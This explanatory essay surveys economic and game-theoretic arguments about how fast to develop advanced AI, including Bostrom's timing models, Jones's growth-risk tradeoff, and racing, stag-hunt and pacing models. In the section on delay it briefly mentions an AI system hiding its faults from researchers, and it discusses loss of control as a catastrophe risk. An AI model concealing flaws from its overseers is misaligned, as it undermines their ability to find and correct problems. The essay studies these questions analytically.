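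A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* feared that a cap on computing power would push researchers towards radically more efficient methods that they now neglect, and that some of these might work even better at larger scale once the cap was lifted. Stein-Perlman was sceptical, because companies already have good reason to look for such methods, and some improvements become possible only at larger scale. But a rule that stopped only final training runs would let companies continue the experiments that lead to better methods.

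Stein-Perlman recommends planning what will follow a cap before imposing it, such as a gradual increase in the limit. Developers would then take several smaller steps instead of one large one. As Belrose pointed out, the computing power they could legally use would still grow faster than normal while the limit rose. If regulators released a sixteenfold backlog over two years while available computing power continued to grow fourfold a year, training runs could grow sixteenfold a year. If they released it over four years, training runs could grow eightfold a year.

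## The case for rapid development and the cost of delay

Even a slowdown that left no overhang would postpone whatever good advanced AI can do. People who favour speed measure that delay in lives and lost income. They also argue that a slowdown helps hostile governments, that it cannot stop advanced AI from arriving, and that enforcing it requires dangerous powers. Some of these arguments support building stronger models sooner, but others support only spreading existing models sooner, which a country could do while slowing frontier development.

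### Deaths during the wait

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might cure much of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation, and rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

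The simplest calculation considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at once therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − risk that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

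Both limits come from comparing launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose an immediate launch carries a 50 percent risk, and research lowers the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk to 45 percent, which raises the chance of success by 5 points. But about one person in 40 dies during that year and loses a roughly even chance of a very long life, which lowers the average person's chance of such a life by about 1.25 points. Waiting is worth it until the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, when the loss from another year of deaths equals the gain from another year of research.

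*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
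| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The starting risks are inputs that cover a wide range, not estimates. Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If research is very productive, the work is soon done and a long delay is unnecessary. If it achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

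The best delay also depends on how people value future years. Each row of the next table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
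| Life after superintelligence is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| Each extra year of life adds less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

In the last column, the best choice goes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years and back again, although nothing about the technology changes. Two people who agreed on every fact about AI could therefore disagree by decades about when to launch it.

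Bostrom advises developers to move quickly to AGI and then pause before deploying it fully, or to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI first exists, when researchers can study the real system and use its help. In one scenario, AGI arrives in five years, and the best pause after that is about nine months if the starting risk is 20 percent and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. If developers could shorten those five years at will, the best plan at either level of risk would be to skip them entirely and pause for 1.3 years.

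The advice assumes a burst of safety progress and is much weaker without it. There might be no burst if the system hides its faults while researchers study it, as Soares feared. The pause also has to be possible when the time comes. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, so a pause of more than a year would probably need its rivals' agreement.

### Whose lives count

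Old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live five more years should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off generally favours speed, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose and less time to wait.

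Counting future people changes the answer far more. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that our part of the universe could support so many people that each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

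The two papers are consistent because they count different people. The 2003 paper already noted that anyone concerned only with existing people would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected strongly that it leaves out future people. One argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Another said the calculation ignores much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that the analysis covers one part of ethics and should not be treated as the whole. A third commenter defended the narrower focus, arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends.

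The choice of view matters most for modest risks. In Bostrom's 2026 model, an immediate launch is best if the risk is 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year. On the 2003 view, a ten-year delay that cut the same risk to under 2 percent would be far better than launching immediately, provided that other dangers did not grow by as much in the meantime.

### Growth and the value of a longer life

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction faster economic growth could justify. In the simplest model, which Jones set out in a 2023 working paper, people can use a powerful AI for as long as they like. Each year of use makes everyone richer but carries a chance of ending the world. They should stop when

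v(c) = g / δ,

where g is the yearly growth that AI brings, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so v(c) is roughly 6.

If AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year with a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, another year of use is worth the risk, because the risk is equivalent to losing only 6 percent of consumption. If the chance of extinction is 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent and people should not start using AI. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

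As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to what they consume, so at some point they should stop using the AI. In the 1 percent case, they should stop when this ratio, v(c), reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33 percent chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk.

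Jones's second model treats extinction as a single gamble at the start and compares using AI with never using it. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. The first row is close to the case where each doubling of consumption adds the same value.

| | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
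|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because consumption can add only a limited amount of value to a year of life. The model sets no such limit on the value of living longer. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. The growth argument for accepting risk therefore depends mostly on better medicine, as in Bostrom's model, and is much weaker if AI makes people richer but doesn't extend their lives.

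Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table allows.

The cutoffs also don't show that people should accept a risk they could reduce by waiting. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until safety research can't lower the risk any further. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, allows for pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

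### What AI has added to output so far

The growth in Jones's examples is far higher than what AI has produced so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated in November that the construction of data centres had raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom. Companies' spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of national output, but about three quarters of this extra spending went to imports, which added nothing to US output.

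These estimates cover only the effect of extra spending, not any gain from workers using AI. Furman thinks such gains have begun but calls the evidence for them "debatable and not large". The estimates may also be too low, since Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve model behind them tends to show small responses.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also found that AI's effects on national productivity were still small and that most firms used it lightly or not at all. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a report from the think tank CSIS, cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent.

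Models have improved enormously, but most firms have barely begun to use them, so in the next few years the economy may gain more from wider use of AI than from faster progress in frontier models. This doesn't rule out rapid growth from much stronger AI.

### Rivals that keep going

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that does not, which would be especially dangerous if the other government were authoritarian. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order, and sufficiently capable AI could replace them. A dictatorship with the best AI might become almost impossible to overthrow and could coerce other countries. Restrictions could also push AI work towards what Bostrom calls less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states.

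The danger arises only if the delay uses up the lead. Gan therefore treats the lead of about a year as a deadline for every milestone, because a rival could overtake at any stage. The objection is also much weaker against an agreement that binds both sides, if each can check that the other is complying.

Beyond that point, the choice depends on how bad people think authoritarian dominance would be compared with losing control of AI. Suppose a longer delay would cut the chance of losing control by 5 percentage points but raise the chance of authoritarian dominance by 10. The delay is worthwhile only if authoritarian dominance would be less than half as bad as losing control. Someone who regards permanent dictatorship as nearly as bad as extinction should reject the delay, even if they take the risk from AI seriously. But someone who thinks the leading country cannot yet control superintelligence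 has little reason to hurry, because building it first would not give that country the power it wanted.

### Whether restraint can change anything

If advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does, a developer that holds back may only lose influence over how it arrives. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this case in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives lead humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. They think AI that fully replaces workers is inevitable because it is so much more useful than AI that only assists them. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

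The history of GPT-2 gives some support to the case for rapid development. Other groups replicated the model before OpenAI had released it in full, so OpenAI's restraint could only delay access to such a model.

But even on this argument, people can affect the timing, and the dispute over pace is about timing. In Bostrom's models, a delay of a year or two can be very valuable even though superintelligence still arrives. Nuclear power also shows that a useful technology can stall for decades. Barnett and colleagues could answer that power companies had coal and gas to fall back on, while a firm without AI might have no substitute as good.

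People may also be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that they can speed up some relative to others. A developer that cannot prevent autonomous AI might still develop better ways to monitor it before it arrives. Jan Kulveit objects that the Mechanize argument treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. A civilisation that learned to coordinate better could choose its path among the possible technologies.

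Even someone who thinks a highly automated world is inevitable has good reason to delay it if it would be bad. *Water Above the Ocean* largely accepts that technology shapes society, but criticizes the Mechanize essay for spending only a paragraph and a half on why such a world would be good and offering no evidence for it.

### Restrictions that outlast their purpose

A pause might also last longer than anyone intended, and Bostrom suggests this could happen without any plot or mistake. The people who decide whether to launch are usually neither very old nor very sick, so they benefit personally from waiting a few more decades. After those decades, a new group is in charge and has its own reasons to wait.

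Enforcement could also concentrate power. Inspectors would need wide authority to check every large data centre in the world, and Bostrom shares Belrose's fear that this could end in tyranny. If the rules exempted national security, development might move into the armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater risk that someone would use AI to seize power.

The danger depends on the kind of pause. When a front-runner stops on its own, the pause ends once a competitor catches up, and it requires no enforcement system. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a popular movement that stigmatizes the whole technology. A global ban is the hardest to escape because the work can't continue in any country. Governments could reduce the risk by setting an end date or a safety standard that, once met, allows development to resume, though Bostrom doubts that they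 could define such a standard precisely enough.

A permanent ban on advanced AI should worry even people who care mainly about the distant future. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* defines an existential catastrophe as anything that causes extinction or permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. If humanity could not reach most of its potential without advanced AI, a pause with a 1 percent chance of becoming permanent would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one percentage point to offset that chance.

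Rapid development can concentrate power too. A company or government that gets far ahead may be able to control everyone else without a ban. Anyone worried about concentrated power therefore has to compare the power a regulator would gain in a slowdown with the power the winner would gain in a race. Spreading capable models among many users and firms would reduce both risks, but it would also make those models available to criminals.

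### Building sooner and spreading sooner

The fear of a powerful rival is mainly about who has the strongest models, but people also die or lose income when a useful system already exists and nobody near them uses it. A firm that doesn't use today's AI because it lacks money or trained staff will not necessarily adopt next year's. Training workers, updating rules and making existing models cheaper would help such a firm without requiring more capable models.

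Bostrom expects that even AI close to AGI would take time to lower death rates, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Faster trials and wider distribution would therefore save lives however fast AI develops.

Better medicine would also reduce the risk of dying while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay would carry about the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50 percent, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fall to the level of a healthy 20-year-old before superintelligence arrives. Someone who wants to save lives could thus support both the rapid spread of medical AI and slower development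 of frontier AI.

But some benefits probably need stronger models. No existing treatment reverses ageing, and a patient with an incurable disease gains little from wider use of AI that cannot find a cure. Firms may also be holding back because current models make too many mistakes, in which case a better model would spread faster than current ones ever will. Slowing the development of frontier models would hurt these patients and firms.

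Slowing frontier development can take AI away from people who already use it, because safety research needs the same chips. In one of Gan's policies, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops stronger models on its original schedule, at most a year late. Computing power quadruples in a year in this scenario, so after a year's delay the company needs only an eighth of its chips to keep to that schedule, instead of half. If the rest also go to safety research, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, even when that research is only just productive enough to keep the monthly risk under the limit.

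Under this policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and get no services for the first two. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central case assumes, seven and a half months of it at the start is enough, and the five-year loss falls to 4.1 percent. All these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk and progress, not on measurements. The group's own proposal to reserve 70 percent of computing power for customers would avoid the two-year gap but leave at most 30 percent for safety research.

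## Models of racing and cooperation

Companies that would all prefer to be cautious may still rush if none can count on the others to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. In their model and others like it, the difficulty depends mostly on how dangerous the technology is and how much rivals can see of one another.

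### How a close rival erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

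A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by d. The second team can win only if its own safety is below s − d, so winning is worth at most s − d to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e. The second team therefore gains by cutting corners only if

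s − d > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader chooses a safety level of d/e, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1, because any more care would tempt the second team to overtake.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance is 60 percent. If enmity is 0.2 or less, it can choose complete safety. The leader wins in every case, and it takes risks only because of pressure from the team behind it.

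To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at zero. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when the range is 0 to 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
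| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more enmity and more teams both increase the danger. So does more information, because a team that knows it has a close rival knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. A wider range of capabilities lowers the risk in every case, since skill then matters more than cutting corners. If the range is wide enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can instead reduce the risk. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

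*International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they found that close rivals are especially dangerous. In their model, investment in safety can also increase the total risk, because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

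### A near finish and a distant one

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a race of many rounds, in which developers can change their behaviour between rounds. Each round, a developer either pays to follow safety procedures or ignores them and moves faster. Developers share a small income from their current products each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

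| Quantity | Value in the main examples |
|---|---|
| Rounds that a careful developer needs to finish | 100 (near finish) or 1,000,000 (distant finish) |
| Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| Income per round, shared between two developers | 4 |
| Cost of safety per round | 1 |
| Speed of a developer that ignores safety | 1.5 times that of a careful one |
| Chance that a developer who always ignores safety loses everything | Varies |
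| Chance per round of catching a developer who ignores safety | Varies |

A developer that ignores safety half the time is half as likely to lose everything as one that always ignores it. A developer caught ignoring safety loses its income for that round.

When the finish is near, the prize is worth 100 per round, much more than the income of 4. Two careful developers tie and split the prize. Two careless developers also split it and finish 1.5 times as fast, but each keeps its share only if it avoids a setback. So if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33 percent, both do better when both are careful than when both are careless.

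Developers have a reason to be careless, because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one. Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns more, and found that careful behaviour wins out only when the chance of a setback is above about 78 percent.

| Chance of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What developers end up doing | Effect of enforcing safety |
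|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignoring safety | Ignoring safety | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Following safety procedures | Ignoring safety | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Following safety procedures | Following safety procedures | None |

With more than two developers, the middle region grows, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them ignores safety and wins.

When the finish is a million rounds away, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers care mainly about their regular income and the chance of getting caught, and most become careful. If setbacks are fairly unlikely, developers may stay careful even though they would earn more on average by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for example by inspecting less.

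This advice doesn't carry over easily to dangerous AI, because welfare in the model means the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues tested setbacks that spread to other developers and found the same results when the finish was near. But if each setback also harmed the public as much as the developer, the 33 percent limit would fall to 17 percent, and enforcing safety would help in part of the region marked harmful in the table.

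Researchers have since turned this kind of race into an experiment. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version in which a safe choice moves a company one step forward and an unsafe choice moves it one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows that a company should never commit to playing safe regardless of what its rival does, because the rival could make one unsafe choice, play safe from then on and win by half a step at almost no risk. At the highest risk level in the study, the only stable strategy is to play safe only if the rival does too.

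### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who think an AI race is unavoidable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this view but illustrates it with the following payoffs, with Country A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A is better off racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

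Now suppose that a race has a 50 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone, whether one country races or both do. Every expected payoff from racing then halves.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. A now does best by holding back if B holds back, but still does best by racing if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last, and which one the countries reach depends on what they expect of each other.

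With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk of catastrophe passes 25 percent, because racing alone is then worth less than 3. If a catastrophe is much worse than falling behind and has a payoff of −6, the threshold is 10 percent. Someone can therefore see the race as a stag hunt either because they think catastrophe is likely or because they think it would be extremely bad.

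Holding back still requires trust. At a 50 percent risk, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. At a 30 percent risk, A needs to be about 88 percent sure that B will hold back.

Both countries also have to believe in the danger. If A puts the risk at 50 percent and B puts it at 10 percent, B expects 3.6 from racing alone and will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, even though it thinks the race is a terrible idea. Evidence that convinces only one government may therefore fail to prevent a race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* includes a tool that lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger.

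### The case against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that governments face a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It accepts two assumptions that people who favour racing usually make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. It then argues that, if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

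The first danger is war, because a country that expected a rival's project to make its nuclear weapons useless might attack the rival's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The racing country could avoid this threat only if its adversaries didn't understand what was at stake, if it kept an enormous project secret, or if its adversaries thought they could win the race themselves. The last condition requires a close race, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader takes the fewest precautions when the race is close.

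The country could also lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when the risk of losing control is highest in theory. Even if an American project meant to defend democracy kept control of its system, the few people who commanded the system could dominate the country and might end its democracy.

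Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. This weakens their argument, because an extremely bad outcome matters less if it is extremely unlikely. With the payoffs above, a government that put the total risk from racing at 2 percent would still race alone unless it valued a catastrophe at −46 or worse. The danger of war partly makes up for this weakness, because war threatens even a government that is confident it can control its AI.

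Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on a wider range of dangers. Besides war and loss of control, they list deliberate misuse, a series of disruptions that together cause society to collapse, and the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has reason to worry about the others.

They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest, which reduces the expected gain from winning a race. They argue that a country's behaviour affects whether its rivals race, so a government that speeds up because it expects a race makes one more likely.

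Other recent work also finds that cooperation can serve countries' own interests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that shared existential risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

But countries act on the dangers they recognise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes loss of control as less familiar than the other dangers a race creates. A government that overlooks this danger may see the race as a prisoner's dilemma when a better-informed government would see it as a stag hunt.

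### The case for racing

A good defence of racing can accept that the danger is real. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI, and called an international safety treaty "fanciful". If a rival will race regardless, a country that holds back still faces much of the risk of catastrophe and may also come under the rival's control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, though they find such certainty implausible.

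Armstrong and colleagues' model also supports an argument for racing. A leader that is further ahead can be more careful without falling behind, so a country might hurry early in order to slow down later. In the model, at an enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 percent.

Hurrying to increase a lead works only if the rival doesn't speed up in response and the two sides don't become more hostile. Suppose a country increases its lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but enmity rises from 0.5 to 1 as a result. Its safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 70 percent.

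A country can do better by staying out of a race even when its rival is certain to race. Suppose a catastrophe counts as −6, and the risk is 30 percent if one country races and 50 percent if both do. Staying out is then slightly better, with an expected payoff of −1.8 compared with −2 for joining, because a second racer adds so much risk.

The case against racing is therefore convincing for a government that thinks the danger is substantial and that its rival would respond to restraint. It is much weaker for a government that puts the risk at a few percent or thinks its rival's plans are fixed. The disagreement is mainly about the size of the risk and how the rival would respond, rather than the logic of the games.

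### When companies can watch each other

In a game played only once, a country has to guess what its rival will do. Real developers can watch each other for years and adjust their plans, which gives them more ways to cooperate.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two companies each advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. A company's profits grow as its own technology improves and shrink as its rival's does. Each advance also risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

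If each company immediately sees when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point another step is too risky even for a company whose rival has already stopped. A company that reaches this point stops, because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. Competition may take the technology further than a monopolist would, but not past that point.

If news that one company has stopped arrives late, both companies may race until disaster strikes. In one of the paper's examples, racing causes a disaster after one period on average, but racing until disaster is self-sustaining only if the news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive. Slow news alone is therefore not much of an obstacle to stopping in this example.

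Distrust does more damage. Suppose each company suspects that the other may be the type that never stops racing. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop together or race forever. With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust increases.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can make cooperation harder before it makes it easier. In an example where each company thinks the other is only about 8 percent likely to be willing to stop, the two can still stop together if the news takes three periods on average to arrive. If it takes one period, they can't, because each would rather keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped. If it takes half a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

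*Racing to Ruin* also considers danger that continues after companies stop, such as the state risk of a model already in use. Greater danger of this kind can make a race last longer, because a company with less future left to protect may take more risks. For a company that discounts the future at 5 percent a year, a step that adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of disaster reduces its expected future profits by 10 percent if the existing risk is 5 percent, but by only 4 percent if the existing risk is 20 percent.

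### Slowing down without stopping

The July 2026 statement on pacing concerned slowing down rather than stopping for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two companies that can change speed at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no risk while the most advanced AI model stays within what safety research can handle, so companies that pace themselves to match it are safe.

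To see when two companies would slow down, suppose that each loses 10 percentage points of yearly profit growth if it slows down alone and 5 points if both do. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research.

- If the risk is below 5 percent a year, both companies earn more by racing, and pacing can't last.
- If it is between 5 and 10 percent, either pacing or racing can last.
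- If it is above 10 percent, pacing can last but constant racing can't, because even a company whose rival keeps racing gains by slowing down for a while.

At a risk of 7 percent, the companies would face a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once. Each would gain by racing alone, but both would be worse off if both raced. Pacing can still last because each company can see the other speed up and can speed up in response.

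The companies in the model count only their own lost profits. At a risk of 4 percent a year, both would race, but the public, which would bear the rest of the damage, might strongly disagree. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took those wider losses into account.

Faster safety research also favours pacing, because companies then give up less growth by matching its pace. If safety research advanced at three quarters of the companies' top speed instead of half, both limits in the example would halve, to 2.5 and 5 percent. Better safety makes cooperation easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas the states in Stafford and colleagues' model respond to it by taking more risk.

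Pacing is harder when companies can hide their models. If a company can race internally for six months before anyone notices, and safety research moves at half its top speed, the company gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When the risk is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if others notice the racing soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal progress.

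This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases the danger. But their teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. Knowing that a rival is close encourages a company to cut corners, while knowing that a rival has slowed down makes it safer to slow down too. An inspection system that confirmed compliance without revealing exactly how capable each company's models were might provide most of the benefit with less of the danger.

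### More companies and more resources

Fudenberg and Koh model only two companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of companies matters when each divides limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, each company puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

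Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they continue to race even though AGI has become a bad bet for all of them. A company that quits would still suffer if another caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay and try to win. This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. The companies also have a selfish reason to support regulation, since a rule that slows everyone relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety.

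The number of competing companies also determines whether giving them more computing power is dangerous. More computing power always speeds up AGI. When few companies compete, it can also make AGI safer, because they put some of it into safety, but when many compete, it increases the chance of catastrophe. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire if only a few companies are racing.

UChicago Harris (2026), summarizing the work, reports two other ways to reduce the risk. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. A government could also fund a project that puts safety ahead of speed, which would encourage private companies to be more careful. A convincing commitment would be hard to make, though, because every company has a reason to promise caution and then hurry.

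### Theft, copying and false alarms

In all of these models, developers advance only through their own work. In reality they also learn from each other's products and publications, as Chinese developers do from American ones, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rival. If the rival copied half of every advance, the leader would have to advance by 0.2 to increase its lead by 0.1. Copying therefore weakens the case for racing to build a lead. It also means that a leader loses less of its lead by slowing down.

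A country can lose its lead at once if a rival steals its AI models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with an enmity of 1, a theft that cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.05 would raise the chance of disaster from 80 to 95 percent. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to provoke espionage. A country that wants time to be careful may therefore gain more from protecting its existing models than from building the next one sooner.

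The models also leave out mistakes about who is complying. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies may learn late what a rival has done, but what they learn is always true. Real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, one strategy that sustains pacing is to race forever once the other side breaks the pattern. If monitoring had a 2 percent chance each month of wrongly reporting a breach, an agreement relying on this threat would have only a 48 percent chance of lasting three years, even if nobody cheated. A milder response would make the agreement more durable but would also give a real cheat more time.

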